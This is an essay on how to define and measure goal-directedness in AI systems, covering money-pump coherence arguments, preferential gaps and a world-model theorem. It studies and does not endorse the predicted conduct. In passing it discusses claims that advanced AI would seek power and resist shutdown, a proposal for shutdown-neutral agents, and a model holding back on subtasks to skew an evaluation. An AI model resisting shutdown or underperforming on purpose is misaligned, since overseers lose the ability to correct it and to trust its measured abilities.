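An observer who cannot find an objective inside a system can still try to infer one from its behaviour. The simplest definition based on behaviour counts a system as an agent if it acts as if it were maximising a utility function, which gives each possible outcome a number for how much the system supposedly wants it. The system does not have to contain such a function. A Sokoban network that always made the best moves for solving its levels would qualify, even if nobody found an objective in its weights.

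The definition is a mathematical relative of Dennett's intentional stance, one of the strategies he described for predicting what something will do. From the physical stance, one uses the laws of physics and what one knows about the thing's composition. From the intentional stance, one treats the thing as a rational agent, works out what it should believe and want, and predicts that it will act on those beliefs and desires. The textbook chapter *Intelligent Agents* similarly presents the idea of an agent as a tool for analysing systems. One could call a pocket calculator an agent that chooses to display 4 when someone enters 2 + 2, but this would not help anyone understand calculators.

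Dennett's test and the definition give different results for the calculator. Dennett asks whether it is useful to describe something as pursuing a goal, while the definition requires only that such a description fit, which it always does.

### The twitching robot

Rohin Shah made this point in 2018 with the example of a robot that only twitches. He was criticising an argument about AI risk that used theorems about consistent choice to conclude that a superintelligent system must pursue goals. His example is also a counterexample to the definition, as a case of over-inclusion. Grace (2021) describes a creature that twitches on the ground and perfectly maximises a utility function that returns 1 if the creature does exactly what it does.

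The same construction works for any behaviour. Let π be a policy, a rule that gives the system's next action a for every history h of what has happened so far. Define

U(h, a) = 1 if π takes action a after history h, and 0 otherwise,

and add up the results over time. Over 100 steps, a robot that follows π collects 100 points, and a robot that departs from π even once collects at most 99. So π is the best possible policy according to U, whatever π is.

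The construction has one hidden assumption, that every policy runs for the same number of steps. Suppose that under π the robot switches itself off on the third step. If it follows π, it collects 3 points. If it departs from π on the third step and then follows it for another ten, it collects 12. A commenter on Shah's post had noticed this and proposed that U should give no points after the first departure from π. The robot that departs then gets only 2 points, and the construction works again. This is a small case of lemma-incorporation, since the commenter found the step that could fail and repaired it.

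In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024) developed a mathematical version of Dennett's idea in which an observer attributes beliefs and goals to a system together. They found that every system has at least a trivial interpretation of this kind, and that some interpretation picks out a unique behaviour if and only if the system is deterministic, meaning that it never chooses at random. Shah's construction proves one direction, since it makes any deterministic policy the only optimal one. Conversely, if tossing a coin between two actions is optimal, both actions must be equally good, so always taking the first is optimal too. Uniqueness therefore depends on whether a system behaves randomly, which has little to do with whether it pursues anything.

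Defenders of the definition cannot easily use monster-adjustment here, because Shah has already redescribed the robot as a maximiser. They could accept the result and call everything an agent, but then the word would no longer distinguish some things from others. The description also doesn't help predict what the robot will do. If a random-number generator controls the robot's twitches and the robot breaks down on Tuesday, one can say afterwards that it was maximising a function that rewarded breaking down on Tuesday, but nobody could have known on Monday to choose that function.

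### Limiting utilities to states

One repair is to let utility depend only on the current state of the world, not on the history or the action. Suppose the robot has one arm, which is either up or down, and at each step it can move the arm or leave it alone. The twitching robot always moves it. If "up" has a higher utility than "down", the best policy is to raise the arm and keep it there, so the twitching robot does not maximise utility. The same reasoning applies if "down" has the higher utility. If the two are equally good, twitching is optimal, but so is every other policy.

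This excludes the robot unless one allows a utility function that is indifferent to everything. But it also excludes some things that people want, such as hiking a circular route, which ends where it began, or keeping a promise, which depends on what was said earlier. Shah made the same general objection, that utilities over snapshots of the world cannot express everything of interest, and added that there is no reason to assume an AI system would have such utilities.

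The repair also depends on what counts as part of the state. If the room has a clock, the state includes the time, and a utility function can give 1 point for an arm that is up on even ticks or down on odd ones. A robot that starts in the right position then has to twitch to get the maximum score. A diary or a trail of footprints would have the same effect, since each puts part of the history into the present state.

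One reader wondered whether Shah's opponents had used "utility function" to mean only a function of states all along, and added that it would have been up to them to say so. Claiming this afterwards would be monster-barring. A later critic of Shah gave an independent reason for the restriction. Programmers usually train AI systems by grading outcomes, so training would tend to eliminate a preference for running around in circles. Another commenter accepted this reason but pointed out that it is an additional premise about how people build AI systems, and Shah had said only that the argument needed such a premise. With that premise, the restriction becomes exception-barring with a stated domain, and it can be wrong about a system trained differently.

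### Requiring a goal to shorten the description

Another repair is closer to what Dennett had in mind. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* agrees with Shah that every object maximises some utility function, namely one that assigns 1 to whatever the object causes. But if it is a good idea for someone to model a system as a maximiser, the system's behaviour will seem goal-directed, at least to that person. The definition should therefore require a description in terms of goals to do better than one without them.

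*The Blue-Minimizing Robot* describes a robot programmed to find things that look blue and shoot them with a laser. Someone might say that the robot wants to minimise the amount of blue in the world, and then add exceptions for holograms and other cases where this goal doesn't match its behaviour. The essay compares this to overfitting a curve. With enough exceptions, the description of the supposed goal is longer than the program.

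Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, made the comparison exact. They treat a system as a box that receives inputs and returns outputs. A device hypothesis d says directly how likely each output is after each sequence of inputs. An agent hypothesis gives a utility function u and predicts that the system will usually choose the best action for u, with some rate of error. The observer gives every hypothesis a weight that is larger for shorter descriptions. If ℓ(d) is the length of d in bits, the total support for the device view is

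M(device) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(d)) × (probability of the observed outputs according to d),

and the agent view has a corresponding sum over utility functions. Starting from even odds, the probability that the system is an agent is

M(agent) ÷ (M(agent) + M(device)).

Orseau and colleagues apply this idea informally to examples from Dennett. Newton's laws predict a falling stone's path more easily than the claim that the stone wants to reach the ground, which leaves its parabola unexplained. A thermostat is a borderline case because "heat when it is too cold" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple. The intentional stance suits AlphaGo's policy network, which plays Go well even without its usual search program, because "it wants to win at Go" is much shorter than the huge list of numbers in its mechanical description.

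If the network merely reacts to each position, it would not be an optimiser under the internal-search definition. Comparing lengths also avoids some of Filan's difficulty with source code. He complained that anyone who has a program's code no longer needs to call the program an optimiser, but AlphaGo's weights are equally long whether or not someone has them.

### A comparison in bits

These lengths can be calculated for a made-up warehouse with 64 floor squares, where a robot moves one square at a time in one of four directions. Naming a direction takes 2 bits and naming a square takes 6. Describing a repeating pattern of moves takes 4 bits for its length plus 2 bits for each move. A planner, a program that finds the shortest route to a given square, takes 100 bits.

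The first robot twitches left and right 100 times. The second is a courier that goes to the same square every day by the shortest route. Someone rearranges the shelves each night, so the route changes daily, but it always takes 12 moves. Referring to the positions of the shelves doesn't add to the complexity of either kind of description, and using the planner doesn't add to the complexity of the goal descriptions.

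| Behaviour | Shortest mechanical description | Shortest goal description |
|---|---|---|
| Twitching, 100 moves | 8 bits | 8 bits |
| Courier, 1 day | 24 bits | 6 bits |
| Courier, 3 days | 72 bits | 6 bits |
| Courier, 10 days | 106 bits | 6 bits |

The mechanical description of the courier grows by 24 bits a day, so eventually a description that includes the planner and the destination, which take 106 bits, is shorter. The courier's goal is only the name of a square. The twitching robot's goal is Shah's utility function, which has to specify the pattern of moves that receives 1 point. That function therefore contains the mechanical description and cannot be shorter than it.

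The twitching robot's goal description and mechanical description tie, which is better than calling the robot an agent but not quite right. Counting the planner's length as part of the goal description would break the tie, since the twitching goal would then take 108 bits. But the courier's goal would take 106 bits, the same as its mechanical description after ten days, and the courier would stop looking like an agent. Orseau and colleagues recognised both sides of this problem. If devices can contain any program, some device includes an interpreter for agents, and a mechanical description can never be worse than a goal description by more than the length of that interpreter. One can penalise devices for computation time, but if agents are not penalised for the time they spend planning, everything may start to look like an agent.

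They suggest correcting this by counting the length of the goal twice. The twitching robot's goal then counts as 16 bits against 8, and the courier's as 12 bits against 106, so both verdicts are right. However, they offer the factor of two only as an example of how to compensate. The theory doesn't require that number, and a factor of 1.5 would give the same verdicts here. The choice of factor is therefore ad hoc, although the comparison of lengths is not.

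### Kosoy's version

Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI alignment, proposed a related test that also asks how hard the goal is to achieve. In one form, the support for the claim that a system with policy π has goal U is proportional to

2^(−K(U)) ÷ P(a random policy does at least as well by U as π),

where K(U) is the length of the shortest program for U. Taking logarithms turns this into the number of bits of optimisation, as in Yudkowsky's measure, minus the number of bits in the description of the goal. A goal that is as complicated as the behaviour it explains gains nothing.

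The result depends on what "random policy" means. If it means picking each move at random, the chance of matching 100 twitches is 1 in 4¹⁰⁰, or 2⁻²⁰⁰, and the twitching robot scores 200 − 8 = 192 bits, which is far too high for a robot that only twitches. If it means running a random program, simple patterns are much more likely, and the chance is around 2⁻⁸. The score is then about 0 for the twitching robot and about 100 for the courier after ten days. The measure has to account for the simplicity of the behaviour as well as the simplicity of the goal, or any regular movement will look purposeful.

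### Experiments with trajectories

Orseau and colleagues tried a simplified version on a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The device hypotheses were rules that determined each move from the previous move and whatever was in front of the system. The agent hypotheses were four goals, one for each balloon. The table shows how many bits are needed to describe several paths under each view, converted from nats in the original. The view that needs fewer bits is preferred.

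| Path | As a device | As an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | 26 | 54 |
| Turning whenever it meets a wall | 29 | 66 |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 26 | 16 |
| To the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 121 | 104 |
| Towards one balloon, then another | 93 | 44 |
| Random moves for 100 steps | 204 | 208 |

The path to the blue balloon shows that an agent does not have to be efficient. The balloon was hard to reach, so arriving there at all was good evidence of a goal. Intuitions about the wall follower might go either way, because one could say that it wants to avoid walls, but a simple rule predicts its behavior much better.

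The agent cost for the change of balloon is low only because Orseau and colleagues allowed agents to switch goals. Without this allowance, the cost was 133 bits and the system was classified as a device. They added the allowance because earlier research had found that people often change goals midway, and it adds very little to the agent cost when an agent never switches. The allowance lets the definition include a case it had wrongly excluded, and evidence from outside the test case supports it, so it is a better change than the factor of two.

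The experiment is a weaker test of the general theory than it may seem. The list of possible goals did not include "run in circles", so the system that ran in circles could not have been classified as an agent with that goal. The list was short and already excluded Shah's utility function, so the preference for short descriptions was not needed to rule it out.

### Choosing the language

The length of a description depends on the language. Suppose a language has a one-bit word, "zib", meaning "maximise the utility function that rewards twitching left and right". In this language the twitching robot's goal takes one bit to describe, and if the robot's mechanical description still takes about 8 bits, it counts as an agent.

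The invariance theorem, a standard result, limits the problem in some cases. It shows that the choice between two general-purpose programming languages changes the length of a description by at most a constant, because a translator of fixed length can convert one language to the other. Orseau and colleagues note that an observer's initial bias therefore soon disappears as evidence accumulates. This holds for predictions, but not always for the verdict on agency. The mechanical description and the zib description predict exactly the same twitches, so no further twitch can favour one over the other, and any advantage the language gave one of them at the start will remain.

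Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter proved in 2015 that a bad choice of language can do much more harm to an agent that acts on its beliefs. They studied AIXI, Hutter's theoretical model of an ideal agent, which considers every computable environment and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. For any computable policy, such as doing nothing, one can design a language in which the most likely environment gives rewards normally while AIXI follows that policy but stops them forever once it deviates. AIXI then follows the policy for as long as it expects a reasonable reward from doing so. It never learns that deviating wouldn't end its rewards, because it would have to deviate to find out.

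Leike and Hutter also examined a measure of intelligence by Shane Legg and Hutter, which averages a policy's rewards over all computable environments with the same preference for short programs. They concluded that the measure is subjective, because the choice of language can give any computable policy a score close to the maximum. Their theorems concern an agent's beliefs about its environment. An observer who attributes goals is in a safer position, because they keep receiving new evidence whichever robot they watch. In both cases, though, "use the simplest description" is incomplete until someone specifies a language.

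The obvious defence is to allow only natural languages, without words like "zib". Whether this is monster-barring depends on how the defender decides what is natural. If the defender calls a language unnatural because it makes the twitching robot an agent, he repeats Alpha's Perfect Definition, and the test can never give a wrong verdict. Appealing to the simplest language does not help, because measuring the simplicity of languages itself requires a language.

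A defender can instead choose a language before looking at the cases and then keep it. This restricts the defender because few goals can have short descriptions. There are only 1,023 strings of fewer than 10 bits, so no language can give more than 1,023 goals a description that short. But a robot that makes 100 choices between left and right can behave in 2¹⁰⁰ ways. Someone can rig a language in favour of a few behaviours they already know about, but not in favour of most of the behaviours they might meet later. The definition is still relative to a language, but fixing the language in advance prevents the defender from adjusting it to suit each case. Orseau and colleagues acknowledged this relativity by calling their definition of agency relative in the title of their paper. Two observers with different background knowledge may still disagree about the thermostat without either being mistaken.

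### Scoring how well a goal predicts behaviour

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, avoided description lengths and measured how much better a goal predicts a system's decisions than chance does. Their measure is called maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. Given a utility function U, they first work out how an agent pursuing U would behave at every level of competence. For a single decision, the probability of choosing option d is proportional to

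exp(β × the expected utility of d),

where a higher β means a more reliable agent, and β = 0 means one that chooses at random. Among all policies that achieve a given average utility, this one is the most random, so it assumes nothing about the agent beyond how well it does. MEG is then

the maximum over β of the average of Σ [log p(decision) − log(1 ÷ number of options)],

where p is the probability that the model gave to the decision the system made, and the sum runs over all its decisions.

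Their example is a mouse that smells cheese to its left or right and goes towards it 80 per cent of the time. The best-fitting model predicts that the mouse will go towards the cheese with probability 0.8. This model's average log score is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50, while a random guess scores ln 0.5 = −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19 nats, or 0.28 bits. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69 nats, which is exactly 1 bit. Ten perfect choices therefore give 10 bits of evidence, which favours the goal over chance by about 1,000 to 1.

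MacDermott and colleagues proved that multiplying U by a constant doesn't change the score, that purely random behaviour scores 0, and that a system always scores 0 for a utility function it cannot affect. They also tested the measure on a four-by-ten grid with a cliff and gusts of wind. As they made a good policy more random, its score fell towards 0. When they enlarged the target area, the score of the best policy for that target also fell, because reaching an easy target is weaker evidence that a system was trying to reach it.

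The twitching robot's score depends on which variables one measures. If utility depends only on whether the arm is up or down, half of the robot's moves favour each position, no value of β predicts them better than chance, and the score is 0. If utility may depend on the robot's own actions, "always move" predicts every decision and the score is 1 bit per step, the highest possible. MacDermott and colleagues note that every deterministic policy is maximally goal-directed towards its own actions, so measuring how strongly a language model aims at the text it produces would tell us little. They therefore leave the actions out of the chosen variables. Including the clock on the wall would still raise the score to 1 bit per step, so the observer also has to choose variables that do not reconstruct the actions indirectly.

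Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, offer further counterexamples. In one, the maze has no cheese; in another, a stone replaces the mouse; in a third, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse ends up in it whatever it does. Random behaviour is as good as any other in each case, and they object that the mouse is then as goal-directed as possible. They acknowledge the theorem about utilities that a system cannot affect, but reply that 0 is also the maximum in such a case and that it is unclear whether the theorem covers the black hole.

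The existing formula handles the black hole without a new clause. If every action has the same expected utility, every value of β predicts random behaviour, so the score is 0 however one draws the causal links. This is also reasonable, because no behaviour would then provide evidence of a goal. A small change to the first example causes more trouble. A mouse that searches an empty maze for cheese, corner by corner, seems to have a goal, but its MEG score for cheese is 0. MacDermott and colleagues accept that a lack of evidence does not show that a goal is absent.

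Rajcic and Søgaard also ask how an observer could tell whether the mouse wants cheese, this particular cheese or relief from hunger. The grid experiment shows a similar problem. When MacDermott and colleagues used the measure to search for the best-fitting utility function, the score stayed high even for large targets, because the policy always headed for the nearest target squares and so its goal seemed to be reaching only those. The measure favours narrow goals because they are harder to achieve by accident. A penalty for long descriptions would favour broader goals, but neither rule guarantees the right level of detail.

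They conclude that goal-directedness is not an objective property, and that the measures show only how well a formal model fits a system. The first claim is stronger than their examples support. Two people who choose the same variables and utility functions will calculate the same score for the same mouse, so the score depends on those choices but not on anyone's opinion of the mouse.

### Language models with a stated goal

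In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025), Tom Everitt and colleagues gave each model a goal, so they did not have to search for one, and measured how fully it used its abilities to pursue that goal. They first tested the abilities separately on subtasks, then used the results to calculate how well the model could do on a larger task if it used them fully. If random behaviour would score 50 points, full use of the tested abilities would score 90, and the model actually scores 70, it has achieved half of the possible improvement over random behaviour. This measure distinguishes a weak system that uses its abilities fully from a strong one that does not, and Rajcic and Søgaard think it might deal with the stone and the black hole.

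Everitt and colleagues tested models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic on tasks that required them to gather information, make a mental effort and carry out plans. They found that most models did not fully use their abilities. A model's goal-directedness was fairly consistent across tasks and distinct from its performance. Prompts that urged the models to try harder had only a moderate effect. AI companies have since replaced these models with far more capable ones, so the method is of more lasting interest than the scores.

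Starting from a stated goal is a form of exception-barring, because it restricts the definition to goals a system has been given. This excludes the twitching robot, which was not given the goal of twitching. But a model can score low either because it lacks persistence or because it is pursuing another goal, and the test does not distinguish between the two. A model that also holds back on the subtasks would seem less able than it is, which would raise its goal-directedness score.

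### Alice's button

All these tests compare a system's behaviour with its effects, but someone with false beliefs may not intend those effects. Alice, who loves paintings but has been deceived into destroying them with her button, is the clearest case. If she always presses the button, MEG gives her the maximum score for paintings, because it counts consistently bad results for a goal as equally strong evidence as consistently good ones. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that such cases could be given a negative sign. That would make Alice's case worse, because her score would then indicate that she is working against paintings.

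The commenter who invented Alice in the discussion of *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization* raised her as a problem for Kosoy's test and proposed solving it by considering all the worlds in which she could have received the same evidence. If the button creates a painting in 99 of every 100 such worlds and destroys one in the other, pressing it adds 0.98 paintings on average. Alice then appears to want paintings, which is the correct result.

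This requires a prior, a set of probabilities for the different worlds before any evidence arrives. If the observer uses one prior for everyone, people with a different prior will look foolish or seem to want something else. A woman who likes paintings as much as Alice does, but distrusts anything strangers tell her, might never touch the button. The observer would then conclude that she does not care about paintings. Otherwise, the observer has to use the agent's own prior and find some way to extract it from the agent. The commenter considered this the central problem and did not claim to have solved it.

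Allowing beliefs to vary along with goals also weakens the demand for simplicity. "Alice wants paintings and thinks the button creates them" predicts the same behaviour as "Alice wants to destroy paintings and thinks the button destroys them". The two descriptions are about the same length, so an observer can't use simplicity or predictive accuracy to choose between them while she keeps pressing the button. The observer would have to change her situation, for example by showing her what the button does. If it destroys paintings and she then stops, the first description was right.

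### Predicting behaviour in new situations

Shah raised a related objection in a comment on jbkjr's account of the intentional stance. Arguments about AI risk usually predict that a system will do something new and harmful once it is in use. If "agent" means only that attributing goals has predicted the system's behaviour so far, calling it an agent gives no reason to expect those predictions to hold in new kinds of circumstances. Shah thought the intentional stance explained the human concept of agency well, but that arguments about risk needed something more, such as facts about a system's mechanism or about what training tends to produce. jbkjr replied that one could also require the attributed goal to predict behaviour in new situations. Finding such a goal would require assumptions about how the system works inside, and Shah agreed.

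MEG currently has this limitation. The agent trained on red doors gets the same score in its training mazes for reaching doors as for reaching red things. MacDermott and colleagues add that two almost identical policies can get very different scores if one early choice leads them into different parts of the environment. They suggest checking whether a goal still predicts behaviour after someone intervenes, and hope that tools for examining neural networks will eventually help. Rajcic and Søgaard are sceptical about looking inside networks. They trained up to 1,000 small linear networks on one of two tasks, and a program that read the networks' weights could not identify which task each had learned. But those networks only sorted points into two groups, so the result is weak evidence about networks such as the Sokoban players, whose plans researchers have read and edited.

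The repairs still made the definition usable in cases nobody had discussed before. Shah's construction shows that the original definition gives the same answer for everything. Orseau and colleagues' test gives different answers for a wall follower and a slow walker, and an observer who has fixed the language and the list of goals cannot change those answers afterwards. MEG does the same once the observer has fixed the variables. Both are better explications than the original definition, although the improvement depends on choices that the observer has to make and state. Limiting utilities to states is only a partial repair, since a clock is enough to undo it.

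## Theorems about agents whose missing conditions were found

Shah invented the twitching robot to criticise people who relied on the claim that an agent nobody can exploit must maximise expected utility. Critics can check the arguments for this claim step by step, as they can for a more recent claim that any sufficiently general agent contains a model of its world. Both disputes, like the one about Euler's formula, involve a proof that can be repaired.

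### Money pumps

Suppose someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Starting with C, they pay a penny to swap it for B, another to swap B for A, and another to swap A for C. They now own C again but are three pence poorer. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) examines whether arguments of this kind can show that rational preferences must fit expected utility theory. In each argument, an otherwise rational agent pays for something it could have kept for free, even though it knew in advance what choices it would face. Without that knowledge, the loss might be due to ignorance rather than the agent's preferences.

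Researchers in AI safety have used money pumps to predict that sufficiently advanced AI systems can be represented as maximising expected utility. Their argument, usually called the coherence argument, has two premises. The first is that theorems show that an agent is liable to pursue dominated strategies unless it can be represented this way. A strategy is dominated if another available strategy is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none. The second premise is that sufficiently advanced AI systems will not pursue dominated strategies. Many authors go on to infer that such systems would seek power and resist being shut down.

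In *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets*, one speaker uses the theorems almost as a definition, saying that a system acts like an agent if you can't pump resources out of it. The other speaker relativises this and would only call the system "agent-like with respect to you", since a system that one trader can't exploit might still lose money to a cleverer one.

### The condition of completeness

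The philosopher Elliott Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, argued that no theorem establishes the first premise. He went through the results that people usually cite for it. The best known is by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who proved that one can represent an agent as maximising expected utility if and only if its preferences meet four conditions:

- Completeness: for any two options, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
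- Transitivity: if X is at least as good as Y, and Y is at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z.
- Independence: if the agent prefers X to Y, it still does when both are mixed with the same chance of a third option.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, some gamble between X and Z is better than Y and another is worse.

This theorem is not about exploitation. Dutch book arguments concern bets that guarantee a loss, but they constrain only an agent's degrees of belief. The complete class theorem concerns dominated policies, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive. Thornley traces the mistaken premise to a 2007 paper in which he thinks Steve Omohundro overlooked completeness.

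Completeness is a real restriction on preferences, even though an agent always has to choose something. An agent can lack a preference between two options in two ways. If someone is indifferent between two pots of ten dollars, adding a dollar to either pot makes them prefer it. Someone may also have no preference between a Fabergé egg and their long-lost wedding album, and still have none after a dollar is added to the egg. Thornley calls this a preferential gap, and completeness rules it out.

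### The losing route and how to avoid it

Let A be the egg, A+ the egg with a dollar, and B the album. The agent prefers A+ to A and cannot rank either against B. No utility function fits these preferences, because B would need the same utility as both A and A+, while A+ needs a higher utility than A.

The philosopher Ruth Chang described a money pump for such preferences in 1997. The agent starts with A+.

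1. Someone offers to swap A+ for B. The agent does not prefer A+ to B, so it may accept.
2. Someone then offers to swap B for A. The agent does not prefer B to A, so it may accept again.

The agent now has A, although it could have kept A+. Each swap was compatible with its preferences, but making both is a dominated strategy.

Thornley replied that the agent need not accept both swaps. It can follow the rule of never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. After giving up A+ for B, it will refuse to swap B for A, so it ends with B, which is not worse than A+.

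He also proved that this rule never makes the agent act against its preferences if its strict preferences are transitive and it can foresee its later choices. Suppose the agent turns down X and then faces a choice between Y and Z. Because it looked ahead, at least one of these is not worse than X. The rule could make the agent act against its preferences only if it excluded Y for being worse than X and so forced the agent to take Z, when Z is worse than Y. But then, by transitivity, Z would also be worse than X, which contradicts the fact that at least one of the two is not.

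The agent with the gap is therefore a counterexample to the first premise. It is also a local counterexample in Lakatos's sense, because it breaks the step in the money-pump argument from "the agent may accept this swap" to "the agent will accept it whatever it has given up before". Bales set out the argument from exploitation separately in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* and also concluded that it fails, though he thought the way it fails was useful for working out how to model advanced AI.

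### Writing completeness into the theorem

The simplest repair is to add the missing conditions. An agent with complete and transitive preferences that avoids dominated policies acts as an expected-utility maximiser. Shah and Thornley agreed in a debate that a theorem of roughly this form exists. Adding the conditions is lemma-incorporation, but nobody had to discover the missing condition the way Beta did with ring-shaped faces. Von Neumann and Morgenstern had listed completeness explicitly, and later authors left it out when they summarised the mathematics in words.

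Shah thought Thornley was reading those summaries too strictly, because an English sentence cannot include every assumption of a theorem. He proved a small coherence theorem to show that such theorems exist. Suppose an agent has a price, positive or negative, for moving from any possible world to any other, and no round trip makes it pay more than it receives. If it would pay to go from world 1 to world 2, and from 2 to 3, then someone would have to pay it to go from 3 back to 1, because otherwise the round trip would be a money pump.

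Thornley accepted the proof but pointed out that it rules out only cycles, which is much weaker than requiring von Neumann and Morgenstern's four conditions. Shah himself noted that his set-up already assumed completeness, since the agent has a price for every move. The assumption is easy to miss because it is in the notation rather than stated as a premise.

The repaired theorem is true, but it now supports the prediction about AI only if there is a separate reason to expect complete preferences. Gustafsson's money pumps for the other conditions, transitivity, independence and continuity, also assume completeness. Shah agreed that coherence theorems alone cannot establish AI risk, but he thought there were plausible arguments, not based on exploitation, for expecting AI systems to have goals.

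### Whether preferential gaps would last

Other defenders tried to show that agents with gaps in their preferences would not keep them. In an earlier essay, John Wentworth had described an agent that never trades anchovy pizza for mushroom or mushroom for anchovy, and he saw nothing wrong with it. Four years later, in *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and Lorell withdrew this view and argued that incomplete preferences do imply a dominated strategy, because the agent could do better by committing to more complete ones.

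An invented example shows how this could happen. An agent prefers one basket of fruit to another only if it has more apples or more pears and no less of the other, and it judges gambles by the average number of each. Tomorrow a coin toss will decide which of two offers it receives:

- Heads: give up one apple and receive three pears.
- Tails: give up one pear and receive three apples.

The agent has a gap about each offer, so it may decline whichever one it gets. But if it commits today to accepting whichever one it gets, it gains on average one apple and one pear, since (−1 + 3)/2 = 1 for each fruit. Declining both offers is therefore dominated. An agent that always trades when the trade increases its total fruit acts as if it were maximising apples plus pears, which is a complete ranking.

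*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen, 2023) disputed Wentworth and Lorell's conclusion and presented theorems about how agents with gaps in their preferences can avoid dominated strategies. In the fruit example, the agent can compare whole plans before the coin toss, choose the plan to accept both offers, and carry it out without changing its general preferences about fruit.

The remaining disagreement is about how much the gap still affects the agent's behaviour. Participants called the problem "trammelling", meaning that an agent's past choices or plans gradually restrict it until it behaves as though its preferences were complete. Thornley's rule has a mild trammelling effect. If the agent gives up A+ for B on Monday, it must refuse to swap B for A on Tuesday, and an observer would think that it ranks B above A. If it forgets Monday's choice overnight, an exploiter can run the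 money pump over two days. A defender of the rule therefore has to say where one decision problem ends and the next begins. A commenter on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* objected that Petersen had not used "trammelling" in its usual sense, and that his proposal made all the trammelling happen at the start, when the agent settles on a plan.

The answer matters for a safety proposal by Thornley, who wants to build agents with preferential gaps between shutting down sooner and shutting down later, so that they have no reason to give up anything to influence the shutdown button. If capable agents tended to close such gaps, the proposal would not work for long.

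Wentworth and Lorell's reply counts as an argument because it identifies a loss and a way to avoid it without changing the meaning of "agent". But it supports a weaker claim than the original premise, because the agent has to know the odds of future offers and be able to commit itself, and the offers have to be favourable on average. If each offer had exchanged one fruit for one fruit, the average gain would have been zero, and the agent would have had no reason to close the gap.

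Some other replies come closer to monster-barring. One critic compared agents with gaps in their preferences to a rock, which nobody can exploit because it wants nothing, and placed them somewhere between rocks and agents. This makes complete preferences part of what it means to be an agent, so an unexploited agent with gaps could never count against the premise. The comparison has some merit, since an agent with gaps everywhere would have no reason to do anything. But the agent with the egg and the album has only a few gaps and still pursues what it prefers.

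Another reply was that decision theory concerns only outward behaviour, and that an agent following Thornley's rule behaves like a maximiser. This reply is monster-adjustment, and it works for a single sequence of choices. It fails if the same agent chooses B over A+ in one problem and A over B in an unrelated one, because a fixed utility function over the three items would then have to rank A at least as high as A+, even though the agent prefers A+ to A. A utility function over complete histories could still fit these choices, but one can also be fitted to the twitching robot's behaviour.

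A more promising reply is that for any capable agent with gaps in its preferences, someone could build an equally capable agent without them, and it would often be simpler. That would be a reason to expect designers or training processes to produce complete preferences. But this is a claim about how people develop AI, which a theorem about exploitation cannot establish.

### The world-model theorem

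The other theorem concerns what an agent must know. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) tried to prove that agents that can achieve many different goals need internal representations of the world. The roboticist Rodney Brooks had argued in 1991 that intelligent behaviour does not need such representations, because the world is its own best model.

The environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions. P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that taking action a in state s leads to state s′. These probabilities never change, and the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent sees the current state and never chooses an action at random.

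A goal is a condition that the agent must meet now, at the next step or eventually. Goals can form a sequence, whose length is called its depth. They can also be alternatives. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either carry out a series of repairs or find an engineer and raise the alarm.

An agent is then a rule that takes a goal and the history so far and returns an action. For every goal up to depth n, it must satisfy

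P(agent achieves the goal) ≥ (1 − δ) × P(the best possible policy achieves the goal),

where δ is the maximum failure rate. If the best policy would achieve some goal 80 per cent of the time and δ is 0.25, the agent must achieve it at least 60 per cent of the time. Nothing in this definition refers to beliefs, desires or consistent preferences. Richens and colleagues regard this as an advantage, since competence is something one can measure.

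They proved that for n greater than 1, anyone who can query such an agent can estimate every transition probability p with an error of at most

√(2p(1 − p) ÷ ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

The estimates together make up a world model, in the sense of a set of predictions about what each action does in each state.

### How choices reveal a probability

In the proof, the agent chooses between two bets. Suppose pulling a lever opens a door 30 per cent of the time. If the agent presses a red button, it succeeds if the door opens at most k times in ten pulls, and if it presses a blue button, it succeeds if the door opens more than k times. The investigator looks only at which button the agent presses first, and repeats the choice for different values of k.

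| k | Chance of success with red (at most k) | Chance of success with blue (more than k) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 97% |
| 1 | 15% | 85% |
| 2 | 38% | 62% |
| 3 | 65% | 35% |
| 4 | 85% | 15% |

An optimal agent presses blue up to k = 2 and red from k = 3. The investigator divides 3 by 10 and correctly estimates the probability as 0.3. If δ is 0.5, the agent may choose the worse bet whenever that bet's chance of success is at least half that of the better one. It could then switch at k = 2, 3 or 4, so the estimate would lie between 0.2 and 0.4.

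Ten pulls correspond to a goal of depth 21, because the first button, each pull and each outcome count as steps. For δ = 0.5 and p = 0.3, the general bound on the error is 0.20 at depth 21 and 0.02 at depth 2,001. Even an agent with δ = 0.99 would reveal the probability to within 0.05 at a depth of about 20,000. Richens and colleagues conclude that even an agent that usually fails needs an accurate model to achieve very long goals. It can still be ignorant of rare events, because a small absolute error may be large compared with a tiny probability.

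### Why short-sighted agents escape

The formula gives no useful bound at n = 1. This could have been a weakness of the proof, so Richens and colleagues looked separately at short-sighted agents, which pursue only goals about the next state. They proved that nobody can learn anything about the size of a transition probability from such an agent's choices, even when every choice is optimal.

Suppose two switches each turn on a lamp, and an agent that wants the lamp on always uses the left one. The left switch may work better, or both may work equally well and the agent may just have a habit. If they work equally well, either choice is optimal, whether their chance of working is 1 per cent or 99 per cent. Equal chances of success could explain every choice a short-sighted agent makes, so its behaviour is compatible with any value of any one probability. The bets on the lever avoid this problem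 because they make the agent weigh the probability of an event against the probability of its opposite.

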